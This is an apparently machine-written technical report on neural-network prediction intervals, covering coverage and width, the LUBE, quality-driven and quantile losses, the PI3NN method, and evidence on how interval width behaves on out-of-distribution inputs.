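# Neural prediction intervals that widen on unfamiliar inputs: coverage losses, wide output biases and the evidence for out-of-distribution detection

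## Prediction intervals, coverage and unfamiliar inputs

A prediction interval has a lower and an upper bound and is meant to contain, with a stated probability, a value that nobody has observed yet. Statisticians have long computed such intervals around fitted lines, and engineers now also train neural networks to output the two bounds directly. Training fits the intervals to the data but does little to set their width at inputs unlike any in the data, where the predictions are often worst. One proposed remedy is to start training with intervals that are far too wide, in the hope that they shrink only near the data.

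### Coverage and width

Regression is the task of predicting a number y from an input x, where x may be a single measurement or a list of them. The usual starting assumption is

y = f(x) + ε,

where f is a fixed but unknown function and ε is noise that averages to zero. The noise may come from minor causes that x leaves out, or from a process that is random in itself. A network trained in the ordinary way outputs one number, its estimate of f(x). That can be too little to act on. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, give the case of a machine due to fail in 60 days: the bare figure may not be enough to schedule a repair, whereas an interval of 45 to 65 days with 99% probability makes scheduling easy.

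Coverage and mean width describe how a set of intervals performs. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals, and mean width is the average distance from lower to upper bound. The coverage target is the desired share, commonly 95% or 99%. Here are ten invented machines, each with a predicted interval and the day it failed.

| Machine | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Failed on day | Inside? |
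|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 65 | 20 | 58 | yes |
| 2 | 30 | 46 | 16 | 41 | yes |
| 3 | 70 | 94 | 24 | 73 | yes |
| 4 | 52 | 70 | 18 | 66 | yes |
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 12 | 35 | no |
| 6 | 61 | 83 | 22 | 80 | yes |
| 7 | 38 | 54 | 16 | 47 | yes |
| 8 | 80 | 110 | 30 | 84 | yes |
| 9 | 25 | 39 | 14 | 28 | yes |
| 10 | 55 | 83 | 28 | 71 | yes |

Nine of the ten values lie inside their intervals, so coverage is 90%. The widths add up to 200 days, so the mean width is 20 days. Raising every upper bound by three days would put machine 5's value inside its interval, increasing coverage to 100% and the mean width to 23 days. An interval of 0 to 1,000 days for every machine would also reach 100% coverage but would be useless, so coverage and mean width need to be judged together. Pearce and colleagues based the quality-driven (QD) loss, a training objective, on the trade-off between these two quantities.

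### Two kinds of interval, two kinds of doubt

A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which is a range for f(x), the average outcome at x. Penn State's course page *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains the difference with skin cancer mortality at different latitudes. Suppose the average rate at 40 degrees north were known to be exactly 150 deaths per 10 million people, with a standard deviation of 20 between places. The confidence interval would shrink to a point, but the rate would still vary from town to town. If the rates follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the average, between 110 and 190.

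In practice the average is an estimate too. For a straight line fitted to n observations, the variance of a new value around its prediction is

s² × [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where s² is the estimated noise variance and x̄ the average input. The formula for the confidence interval is the same without the leading 1. Take s = 20, set x at the average input and go two standard errors either way. With 25 observations the confidence interval reaches 8 on each side and the prediction interval 40.8. With 400 observations the figures are 2 and 40.05. Sixteen times the data removes most of the first interval and hardly touches the second.

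The leading 1 stands for data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data one collects. The other terms stand for model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the fitted function that more data would reduce. If the two are independent, their variances add. Data noise with a standard deviation of 3 and model uncertainty with a standard deviation of 4 give a total standard deviation of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25, and no amount of data will bring that total below 3. Pearce and colleagues note that model uncertainty grows in regions with little data.

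In the straight-line formula, this growth comes from the last term, which increases with the squared distance from the average input, so an ordinary fitted line already has intervals that widen away from the data. This widening depends on the assumption that the relation is a straight line, and Penn State restricts the formula to inputs within the scope of the model. A network that outputs only two bounds has no such distance term, so something else must make its intervals widen.

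Researchers disagree about how cleanly model uncertainty can be separated from data noise. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five image classifiers on one collection of photographs and tested them on a mixture of similar photographs and pictures of house numbers. Their estimate of model uncertainty rose and fell with their estimate of data noise, and it was not systematically higher for the house numbers. They propose a third kind of uncertainty, domain uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input belongs to the problem at all. Their measurements concern classifiers and a particular entropy formula, so they do not carry over directly to regression. Still, a reader cannot tell from the width of a prediction interval alone how much of it comes from data noise and how much from model uncertainty.

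### Coverage on average and coverage at each input

Suppose a test set has 100 easy inputs and 100 hard ones, and the intervals contain the true value for all the easy inputs and 90 of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 190 out of 200, exactly the 95% target. But a user who has only hard inputs gets 90% coverage, which is twice the miss rate the target allows.

The gap can be much larger. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25, provided that group is at most one patient in twenty and the ranges are right for enough of the older patients. Statisticians call coverage averaged over all inputs marginal coverage, and coverage at a fixed x conditional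 coverage. This report uses "average" and "per-input" coverage instead.

Average coverage is easy to guarantee. Split conformal prediction fits a model on part of the data, ranks its absolute errors on the held-out rest, and, for 95% coverage, uses roughly the 95th percentile of those errors as the distance from the prediction to each bound. The guarantee holds for any model, provided that new data is exchangeable with the held-out data, meaning that the order in which the points arrive carries no information. In this basic form every interval has the same width, so the method can meet its coverage target without widening its intervals on unfamiliar inputs.

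Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman: if inputs are continuous, a method that guarantees coverage at each individual input for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because finite data can never rule out a jump in the outcome at exactly the input in question. Guaranteeing coverage only within large subgroups also requires wide intervals. One can guarantee 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, since the misses then make up at most a twentieth of any such subgroup even if they all fall in it. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method does essentially better than this crude solution. Any useful claim about the interval at a particular input therefore rests on assumptions,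 such as smoothness of f.

### Unfamiliar inputs and what a user may want from them

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training inputs, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one, typically from a region where training data is sparse or absent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish OOD inputs from outliers, since a rare input may still belong to the training distribution. In regression, the usual case is covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between x and y does not. Average coverage on in-distribution test data does not measure coverage on OOD inputs, because the average does not include them.

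For an OOD input, a user might want a wide interval, an interval that still contains the true value, or a yes-or-no alarm. A method can easily meet one of these goals without meeting the others. Suppose the model of the ten machines has learned only from machines under ten years old, and someone applies it to a thirty-year-old machine.

- It outputs 20 to 120 days, five times the mean width, and the machine fails on day 6. The interval is wide and misses. An alarm set to go off at widths above 60 days would have sounded, rightly.
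- It outputs 30 to 50 days and the machine fails on day 40. The interval covers, but the user gets no warning that the prediction was a leap in the dark.
- For a five-year-old machine of a notoriously erratic make, it outputs 20 to 120 days. The width is honest and the alarm is false.

An alarm needs a score, such as the width, and a threshold. How well it detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the order in which the score ranks the inputs. Doubling every width and the threshold leaves the same inputs flagged, while coverage can only rise or stay the same. Good detection is therefore no evidence of good coverage. The erratic machine illustrates another problem, which Li and colleagues raise about classifiers. High uncertainty about the answer is a different property from coming from a different distribution, so a score for one will make mistakes about the other.

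### Networks made of straight pieces

Much of what follows concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For a single input x and one hidden layer, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, write the whole network as

output = b₀ + Σ vᵢ · max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ).

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the hidden weights and biases, vᵢ are the output weights, and b₀ is the output bias. Each unit has a breakpoint at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. It contributes a slope of wᵢvᵢ on one side of the breakpoint and nothing on the other. The sum is piecewise linear, with segments that join at the breakpoints. With several inputs, the breakpoints become lines or planes that divide the input space into regions, and the output is linear within each region.

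A network with two units can serve as a model of interval width:

width = 4 + 3 · max(0, x − 1) + 3 · max(0, −x − 1).

Between −1 and 1, both units output zero and the width is 4. Outside that range, the width grows by 3 per unit of distance, reaching 16 at x = 5 and x = −5. Raising the output bias from 4 to 40 adds 36 everywhere, so the width becomes 40 between −1 and 1 and 52 at x = 5. The output bias moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, which the hidden and output weights determine.

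Initialisation sets the weights to small random numbers centred on zero before training. Sahs and colleagues prove that the common methods produce rather flat functions, with breakpoints that become scarce away from the origin. Gradient descent then repeatedly computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, a measure of error on the training data, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. This calculation uses only training inputs, so a unit that is zero at all of them gets no correction. But the output bias acts equally at every input, so correcting it to fit the training data also moves the output where there is no data.

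Beyond the last breakpoint, a ReLU network's final linear segment continues indefinitely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear soon after leaving the training range, along any direction from the origin. They proved this for very wide networks with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, and observed it in experiments with other depths and widths. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, limit the result to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. They cite experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs moved towards a constant instead. This constant is close to the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that minimises the training loss if the network ignores its input.

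### Why the width should grow

In an example from Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network fitted to x² between −3 and 3 extrapolates beyond 3 along a straight line, roughly 6x − 9. The error is then (x − 3)², which is 1 at x = 4, 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10. An interval that extends 2 either side of the prediction stops covering the curve at about x = 4.4. If the interval instead extends 2 either side at x = 3 and grows by 3 on each side per unit of x, it covers the curve until about x = 6.6. How much further a widening interval covers the curve depends on the curve's shape beyond the training range, which the data does not reveal.

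Wider intervals on unfamiliar inputs can still be useful in practice. Errors tend to grow with distance from the training data, and a width that grows too gives the user a reason to gather more measurements or hand the decision to a person. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) say that predictions should ideally become more uncertain as the shift increases, provided that the shift degrades accuracy. Shift does not always do so. Xu and colleagues show that ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear function correctly when the training inputs cover enough directions, and extra width would be unnecessary in that case.

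Ordinary training does not make intervals widen away from the data. Width is an output of the network, so beyond the data it too follows a straight line, which may rise, stay level or fall. In *PI3NN*, a method that builds intervals from three networks, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) try to make the width rise by bias initialisation. They set the output bias so high at the start that the first intervals are much wider than the data requires, and expect training to shrink them only near the data. But the output bias is the one parameter that affects the width everywhere at once, so lowering it could also narrow the intervals far from the data. The question is whether, where there is no data, enough of the excess width survives training to flag an unfamiliar input or to keep the true value inside the interval.

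## Losses that reward narrow intervals and penalise missed coverage

When prediction intervals start wide, the width that remains after training depends on the loss. For networks that output a lower and an upper bound, the best-known losses combine mean interval width with a penalty for coverage below the target.

### The LUBE loss and its zero-width minimum

Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Lower upper bound estimation method for construction of neural network-based prediction intervals*, trained a single network to output both bounds and put coverage and width into its loss. Engineers call the method LUBE. In the form that Pearce and colleagues give, the loss is

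loss = (mean width / r) × [1 + exp(λ · max(0, T − coverage))].

Here r is the range of the target values, T is the coverage target and λ is a weight that the user sets. If coverage reaches the target, the bracket equals 2 and only the width matters. If coverage falls short, the bracket grows exponentially.

The ten machines from the first section failed between days 28 and 84, so r is 56. With λ = 50 and a 95% target, their intervals (mean width 20, coverage 90%) have a loss of 4.7. Raising every upper bound by three days brings coverage to 100% and reduces the loss to 0.82. If every interval instead shrinks to a single point that misses, coverage is zero and the bracketed term is about 4 × 10²⁰, but the loss is zero because the width is zero. The loss can go below zero only if some upper bounds drop below their lower bounds.

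Intervals that have some width but miss every point have an enormous loss, which usually keeps training away from the useless zero-width solution. But once coverage is zero, the bracketed term stops changing, so the loss is proportional to the width and narrowing the intervals further lowers it. Pearce and colleagues found that networks did occasionally end up with zero-width intervals. Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024) state the LUBE loss slightly differently in *Tube Loss*, with an exponential term that vanishes once coverage reaches the target. The width still multiplies everything, so the minimum at zero width remains.

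Khosravi and colleagues believed that gradient descent could not minimise their loss, so they used simulated annealing, which searches by trying random changes to the weights. Others used genetic algorithms or particle swarms instead, and applied LUBE to wind speed, electricity demand and landslides. Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* that training with the available losses still did not always converge, and that not all the networks that converged gave optimal intervals.

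### Deriving the quality-driven loss

Pearce and colleagues kept LUBE's aim of finding the narrowest intervals that reach the coverage target, but derived the penalty from a probability model. They constructed their QD loss in four steps.

They first average the width over only the intervals that contain their target, because the loss should not reward an interval that already misses for shrinking further. For the ten machines, this excludes machine 5, whose 12-day interval missed, and gives a captured mean width of 188/9, or 20.9 days.

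Next comes a model of the number captured. Take a batch of n training points, the random subset that gradient descent uses for one update. If each interval contains its target with probability T, independently of the others, then the number captured, m, follows a binomial distribution, and the likelihood of m is

C(n, m) · Tᵐ · (1 − T)ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m points from n. Independence may fail for points that lie close together. Pearce and colleagues consider it good enough for a randomly drawn batch.

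The factorials in C(n, m) are awkward to compute, so a normal distribution with mean nT and variance nT(1 − T) replaces the binomial. They regard this as a mild assumption for batches of more than about 50. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping constants leaves

(nT − m)² / [nT(1 − T)] = n / [T(1 − T)] · (T − coverage)².

This expression also penalises coverage above the target, which nobody wants to discourage for its own sake. The last step therefore sets the penalty to zero whenever coverage is at or above T. Adding the captured width and a weight λ gives

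QD loss = captured mean width + λ · n / [T(1 − T)] · max(0, T − coverage)².

Pearce and colleagues used λ = 15 on most of their datasets. With that weight, a batch of 100 points and a 95% target, coverage of 90% gives a penalty of about 79. The factor n / [T(1 − T)] is 100/0.0475, or 2,105, and the squared shortfall is 0.0025, so their product is 5.26, which is then multiplied by 15. This penalty is much larger than the interval widths, which average between 0.2 and 2.5 standard deviations of the target variable on the benchmarks below. Capturing 94 points instead of 95 still gives a penalty of 3.2. Zero-width intervals minimise the LUBE loss because it multiplies the penalty by the width, but here the two are added, so such intervals would have a penalty of 28,500.

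The penalty also applies when a batch falls short of the target by chance alone. If true coverage is exactly 95%, the number of points captured in a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the one-sided penalty averages about 8. The loss therefore favours coverage slightly above the target on the training data, which reduces this average penalty. Overfitting can outweigh this effect on new data. In tests with 200 artificial training points and a 95% target, Pearce and colleagues found that single QD networks covered 91%.

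The factor n / [T(1 − T)] was meant to remove the need to retune λ for each batch size and coverage target, but λ still had to vary between datasets, from 4 on one to 40 on another.

### Why gradient descent fails on the exact count

To show the problem with counting captured points, Pearce and colleagues built a network with no biases and one trainable weight, w. Its lower bound is 0.15x and its upper bound is wx. All ten training points have the input x = 1, and their target values are evenly spaced; the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 reproduce the optimum they report. The coverage target is 80%, so the interval may miss two points. The lower bound of 0.15 already misses the point at 0.1, so the upper bound may miss one more, and the best choice is w = 0.9.

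Suppose training starts at w = 1. Reducing w narrows the interval, and the loss falls at the same rate as the width until it reaches its minimum of 0.75 at w = 0.9. At w = 0.89, the interval no longer contains the point at 0.9, so coverage drops to 70% and, with λ = 15, the loss jumps to 10.1. But gradient descent uses the slope of the loss, not its value. Between jumps the penalty is constant, so the slope depends only on the width, and gradient descent keeps reducing w past the optimum.

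The repair is to replace the count with a smooth approximation. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1 around z = 0. Instead of counting a point as captured or missed, the softened loss assigns it the value

σ(s · (y − lower bound)) × σ(s · (upper bound − y)),

with s = 160. A target 0.05 inside the nearer bound then counts as 0.9997, one exactly on the bound as 0.5, and one 0.05 outside as 0.0003. As the upper bound approaches the point at 0.9 from above, the softened coverage begins to fall before the point drops out, and the growing penalty pushes back. With λ = 15, the push balances the pull of the width at about w = 0.925. The answer is slightly cautious, but gradient descent can find it. The width term keeps the exact count, so missed intervals still have no incentive to shrink.

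The sigmoid in the smooth count is nearly flat except close to a bound. A target 0.2 outside the interval counts as about 10⁻¹⁴, and the slope there is also tiny, so the miss lowers coverage but barely moves the bounds. An interval that starts far from its target can therefore get stuck unless nearby points move it through shared weights. The published QD and PIVEN code starts with wide output biases, which a later section discusses.

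### Widths where there are no training inputs

The loss does not determine the interval at inputs without training points, as the same small network shows. After ideal training its bounds are 0.15x and 0.9x, so at x = 1 the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.9 and has a width of 0.75. There are no training points at x = 2, where the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.8 and is twice as wide, or at x = 0, where both bounds are zero and the interval has zero width. Pearce and colleagues remark that the upper bound of 1.8 has little basis.

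The doubling comes from multiplying by x, though it may look like a sensible response to unfamiliar input. With an output bias, the upper bound could be any line that passes through 0.9 at x = 1. Here are three such lines, with the lower bound still at 0.15x.

| Upper bound | Width at x = 0 | Width at x = 1 | Width at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9x | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 1.9 − x | 1.9 | 0.75 | −0.4 |

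All three have the same QD loss. The width at x = 2 grows in one, shrinks in another and turns negative in the third, where the upper bound has crossed below the lower one. More data at x = 1 would not help choose between them.

The loss also leaves larger networks unconstrained away from the training inputs. It is computed only from the bounds at those inputs, so two networks that agree there have equal losses, however much they differ elsewhere. The architecture, the initial weights and the path of gradient descent determine which network training produces. Bias initialisation is meant to favour networks whose intervals widen on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in the loss guarantees this. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a single QD network captures data noise but not model uncertainty, and they train ensembles of QD networks to capture both, as a later section discusses.

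### The benchmark and the fragile training

Pearce and colleagues compared QD with the deep ensemble, which was then the strongest method on the usual benchmarks. Each network in a deep ensemble outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and cutting off the tails of that distribution gives an interval. Both methods used five networks, with a target of 95% coverage. On most of the ten datasets, the researchers held out a random tenth of the data for testing and repeated the experiment 20 times.

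| Dataset | Coverage, deep ensemble | Coverage, QD | Mean width, deep ensemble | Mean width, QD | Change in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 89% | 92% | 0.87 | 1.16 | +33% |
| Concrete | 92% | 94% | 1.00 | 1.09 | +9% |
| Energy | 99% | 97% | 0.50 | 0.47 | −7% |
| Kin8nm | 97% | 96% | 1.14 | 1.25 | +10% |
| Naval | 99% | 98% | 0.31 | 0.28 | −10% |
| Power plant | 96% | 95% | 0.91 | 0.86 | −6% |
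| Protein | 96% | 95% | 2.69 | 2.27 | −15% |
| Wine | 90% | 92% | 2.50 | 2.33 | −7% |
| Yacht | 98% | 96% | 0.30 | 0.17 | −43% |
| Song year | 96% | 96% | 2.91 | 2.48 | −15% |

QD came closer to the coverage target than the deep ensemble: its coverage differed from 95% by an average of 1.5 percentage points, against 3.0 for the ensemble. Pearce and colleagues also report that QD intervals were 11.6% narrower on average across eight datasets. This average leaves out Boston and Concrete, where QD intervals were wider but also covered more, which makes the widths hard to compare. Including them would reduce the average to about 5%, and much of that remaining reduction comes from the yacht data, which has only 308 points. QD intervals were narrower on most datasets, but the size of the reduction was uneven.

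The gain came mostly from dropping the assumption of normally distributed noise. On artificial data with normal noise, a single QD network and a single mean-and-variance network both covered 91% of points, with interval widths of 0.97 and 1.11 respectively. With exponential noise, which is strongly skewed, the QD network covered 91% with a width of 0.84, and the mean-and-variance network covered 93% with a width of 1.07. A softened version of the LUBE loss did about as well as QD in these tests. Pearce and colleagues had expected this, since they saw their contribution as a sounder derivation and easier training.

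They admit that QD was still fragile to train. It needed a lower learning rate than the deep ensemble, was more sensitive to how fast that rate decayed, and took two to ten times as many passes through the data. Salem, Langseth and Ramampiaro (2020), in *Prediction Intervals*, also found QD difficult to train. Their network, which added a point prediction, sometimes produced crossed bounds or a prediction outside its own interval. A further penalty on such outputs greatly reduced both problems. When Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, switched off the coverage penalty for the first fifth of training, the bounds of some networks crossed and never recovered. They conclude that the coverage penalty initially puts the bounds in order.

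Every test set in the benchmark came from the same data as its training set, so the results cannot show how the intervals behave on OOD inputs. A single QD network did not learn the bounds well where the artificial data with exponential noise had few points, which gives a hint of that behaviour.

### Quantile regression and the pinball loss

Quantile regression, which is decades older, reaches the bounds by another route. The q-quantile of an outcome is the value that it stays below with probability q. For a 95% interval, one can estimate the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each input and use them as bounds. The pinball loss for a prediction p and an observed value y is

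q · (y − p) if y ≥ p, and (1 − q) · (p − y) otherwise.

For q = 0.975, a prediction that is too low by 1 has a loss of 0.975, and one that is too high by 1 has a loss of 0.025. Raising the prediction by a small amount reduces the loss by q times that amount for each target above it and increases the loss by 1 − q times that amount for each target below it. These changes cancel out when the share of targets below the prediction is q.

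The quantile loss needs no count over a batch, no sigmoid and no λ. Every target contributes a gradient, however far it lies from the bound, so distant misses still move the bound. It also targets the right coverage for each input, whereas the QD loss targets only the average over a batch. Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for half the inputs and 2 for the other half. The intervals with the smallest average width that reach 95% coverage overall would cover about 97% of the low-noise targets and 93% of the high-noise ones, because an extra percentage point of coverage requires more width where the noise is greater. Quantile regression would target 95% for both halves.

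The pinball loss has the disadvantage of not rewarding narrow intervals. For exponential noise with a mean of 1, the central 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 3.69, while the shortest one runs from 0 to 3.00 and is 18% narrower. Anand and colleagues point out that finding the shortest interval requires trying many pairs of quantiles and refitting both bounds each time. Separately fitted quantiles can also cross. And since the pinball loss is a sum over training points, it constrains the widths elsewhere no more than the QD loss does.

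### What later losses change

Most later proposals address a weakness described above: the weight λ, the fragile training, the missing point prediction or the fixed quantiles.

Su, Ting and Ansel (2018), in *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization*, remove λ. For each point in a batch, they calculate how much its interval would have to expand or shrink about its centre to just reach the actual value. Machine 5's interval, 20 to 32, would have to be 1.5 times as wide to reach day 35. For 95% coverage, they scale every interval in the batch by the 95th percentile of these factors, and the loss is the total width after scaling. Doubling every width halves the factors and leaves the loss unchanged, so training determines only the relative widths. A final scaling on held-out data sets the overall scale. At 90% coverage, their intervals for the sale prices of internet domain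 names averaged $2,756, against $3,437 for the best alternative, and those for the release years of songs averaged 21.3 years, against 22.5. They also had trouble with divergence, and pretrained the network on fixed-width intervals to prevent it.

*PIVEN* (Simhayev, Katz and Rokach, 2020) adds a third output, v, between 0 and 1. The point prediction is v times the upper bound plus (1 − v) times the lower bound, so it always lies inside the interval. Half of the loss is the error of this prediction over all training points, including those that QD's width term excludes. The other half resembles QD's loss, but with √n in place of n / [T(1 − T)], which reduces the penalty of 79 calculated above to 0.375. On the ten benchmark datasets, PIVEN's intervals were on average 4.5% narrower than QD's at a 95% target and 11.2% narrower at 70%. In estimating age from photographs of faces, PIVEN clearly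 beat QD, but the deep ensemble produced narrower intervals at the same 95% coverage.

*Relaxed Quantile Regression* (Pouplin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss that does not tie the bounds to fixed quantiles. It multiplies the target's distances from the two bounds, (y − lower) · (y − upper), which is negative inside the interval and positive outside. For 95% coverage, the loss is 0.95 times this product for a miss and 0.05 times its absolute value for a hit. Widening the interval therefore lowers the loss in proportion to 0.95 for each miss and raises it in proportion to 0.05 for each hit, and the two effects balance at 5% misses. The interval can settle wherever the total loss is lowest, which suits skewed noise. On the kin8nm data, the method's intervals had a mean width of 0.42 at 89.3% coverage, against 0.50 at 91.9% for ordinary quantile regression, so some of the reduction in width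 came from covering less. Because the loss multiplies two errors, outliers affect it strongly, and Anand and colleagues found that outliers can make the bounds cross.

The Tube loss is a two-dimensional version of the pinball loss that fits both bounds at once. A tunable parameter moves the interval up or down towards the values where the data is densest, and an optional penalty narrows the intervals if coverage on validation data is well above the target. Coverage provably approaches the target as the amount of data grows. The dual accuracy-quality-driven loss of Morales and Sheppard (journal version 2025) uses one network for the value and another for the bounds, and adjusts the balance between coverage and width during training.

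QpiGNN, by Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, is for data in the form of a graph, where the prediction for each node also draws on its neighbours. One output gives the centre of the interval and another gives half its width. A function that is always positive produces the half-width, so the bounds cannot cross. The loss is

(coverage − T)² + average distance by which targets lie outside + λ · mean width.

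The middle term provides a gradient even when a target falls far outside the interval, where the softened QD loss provides almost none. Coverage and width still depend heavily on the weight λ. On a network of Wikipedia pages with a 90% coverage target, λ = 0.5 gave 51% coverage at a mean width of 0.03, and λ = 0.1 gave 98% at 0.40. An automatic search for λ gave 96% at 0.23.

Rubi and Katz extend PIVEN so that the network can withhold a prediction. They add two outputs, called gates, which each give an input a score between 0 and 1. The network makes a prediction only if both gates accept the input. In the loss, the interval gate weights each point's contribution to width and coverage, and the value gate weights its contribution to the error of the point prediction. Another penalty applies if the network accepts too few inputs.

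### Tests of these losses beyond the training distribution

| Loss | Test data | OOD inputs among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded interval minimisation | 634,328 domain-name sales, 515,345 songs | no |
| PIVEN | ten tabular benchmarks, face photographs, hand X-rays | no |
| Relaxed quantile regression | tabular benchmarks | no |
| Tube loss | regression benchmarks, forecasting | no |
| Dual accuracy-quality-driven loss | one artificial dataset, eight benchmarks, crop yields | no |
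| QpiGNN | 19 graph datasets | yes, graphs of a different type |
| Selective prediction intervals | 18 tabular and two image datasets | no, only an extreme part of each tabular dataset |

Rubi and Katz tested how well interval width predicts failures on ordinary test data, using the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a wider interval than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 means that width carries no information. Across the 18 tabular datasets, the median AUROC was 0.72 when failure meant a large error in the point prediction, but 0.38 when it meant that the interval missed its target, so the intervals that missed tended to be narrower. Minimising width at a given average coverage should in theory produce more misses among wide intervals, as in the example with quiet and noisy inputs. Apparently the networks' errors in estimating the widths outweighed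 that effect. As a result, refusing to answer when the interval is wide discards many intervals that contained their target. With about 70% of inputs accepted, median coverage was 88.7% when width was used to select them and 94.6% when the gates were used.

Rubi and Katz also tested whether refusals increased on unusual inputs. In each tabular dataset, they took the input variable that best tracked the error and selected the 20% of test points with the highest values of that variable. With the threshold fixed, the share of refusals among these points rose by 19 percentage points for the learned gate and by only 5 for interval width. Rubi and Katz call this weaker evidence than a test on deliberately corrupted inputs, because they already knew the errors when they chose the variable. The training data also contained such points. Still, if width responds so little to extreme inputs that the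 training data covered, there is little reason to expect a strong response to inputs it did not cover.

Park and colleagues added noise to the node features of a random graph. As the noise grew, QpiGNN's mean interval width rose from 0.66 to 0.83 and its coverage stayed near the 90% target. An adapted version of relaxed quantile regression kept a width of about 0.77 and covered 84% to 85%. In a companion experiment that added noise to the target values instead, QpiGNN's intervals also widened, from 0.44 to 1.05. A network does not receive the target of a test point, so its intervals can respond to such noise only if it trained on noisy targets. The network in the first experiment probably trained on noisy features too, in which case its wider intervals reflect noise it had learned rather than a response to unfamiliar inputs.

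In their transfer experiment, Park and colleagues tested QpiGNN on OOD inputs by training it on one type of artificial graph and testing it on others. Networks trained on random graphs with a varied structure achieved at least 89% coverage on most other types. Networks trained on simple graphs, such as trees, did much worse on irregular ones. Their coverage fell below 20%, against a target of 90%, on graphs in which a few nodes have very many links. Park and colleagues describe these networks' intervals as narrow.

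## PI3NN: three networks trained on squared error and scaled to a coverage target

With the losses described so far, a single training run has to place the bounds, reach the coverage target and limit the width, and most of these losses need a weight to balance the three aims. For PI3NN, Liu and colleagues instead train three networks on squared error, with no coverage target in the loss. They then choose two multipliers that scale the intervals so that the required number of training points lies outside them. An optional step, bias initialisation, changes only how training starts for two of the networks.

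### The four steps

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with an artificial dataset in which the output is x³ plus noise, for x between −4 and 4. Half of the noise values are positive and follow the upper half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30. The rest are negative and follow the lower half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. With 1,000 training points and a coverage target of 90%, 50 points should lie above their intervals and 50 below.

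Step 1 trains a network f to predict y by minimizing squared error, with penalties on large weights to limit overfitting. Squared error is smallest when f outputs the average target at each input. The noise here averages about 8, so the ideal f is about x³ + 8.

Step 2 adds a constant ν to f, shifting the curve until half of the points lie above it. Before the shift, about 60% of the points lie below the curve x³ + 8, because the large noise values are all positive. In this example ν is about −8, which brings the curve back to x³, the median of y at each input.

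Step 3 trains two networks to estimate the spread on each side of the shifted curve. Network u learns how far the 500 points above the curve are from it, and network l does the same for the 500 points below. Because both minimise squared error, they approximate average distances, about 23.9 for u and 8.0 for l. Both networks end by taking an absolute value, so neither can output a negative distance.

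Step 4 sets the bounds to

upper bound = f(x) + ν + α · u(x),
lower bound = f(x) + ν − β · l(x),

and finds the multipliers α and β by bisection, which repeatedly halves a range that contains the answer. If the search for α starts with the range from 0 to 5, it proceeds like this:

| α tried | Points expected above the upper bound | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 23 | too few, so lower α |
| 1.25 | 159 | too many, so raise α |
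| 1.875 | 67 | too many, so raise α |
| 2.19 | 40 | too few, so lower α |
| 2.03 | 53 | too many, so raise α |

This search and the search for β both converge to 2.06. The final interval extends from 16.4 below x³ to 49.3 above it, so it is lopsided in the same way as the noise.

For N training points and a coverage target T, the number of points to leave outside the interval on each side is N(1 − T)/2, rounded up. A point lies above the upper bound exactly when its upward residual divided by u(x) exceeds α. Step 4 therefore amounts to finding a quantile of these ratios, and one could do this by sorting the 500 ratios and taking any α between the 50th and 51st largest.

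### What determines the multiplier

For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the average upward residual is σ · √(2/π), or 0.798σ. The upper bound of a 90% interval lies 1.645σ above the median, so the multiplier α is 1.645σ / 0.798σ = 2.06. Because σ cancels out, α depends on the shape of the noise and the coverage target, but not on the size of the noise.

| Noise above the median | α for 90% | α for 95% | α for 99% |
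|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.98 |
| Normal | 2.06 | 2.46 | 3.23 |
| Exponential | 2.30 | 3.00 | 4.61 |

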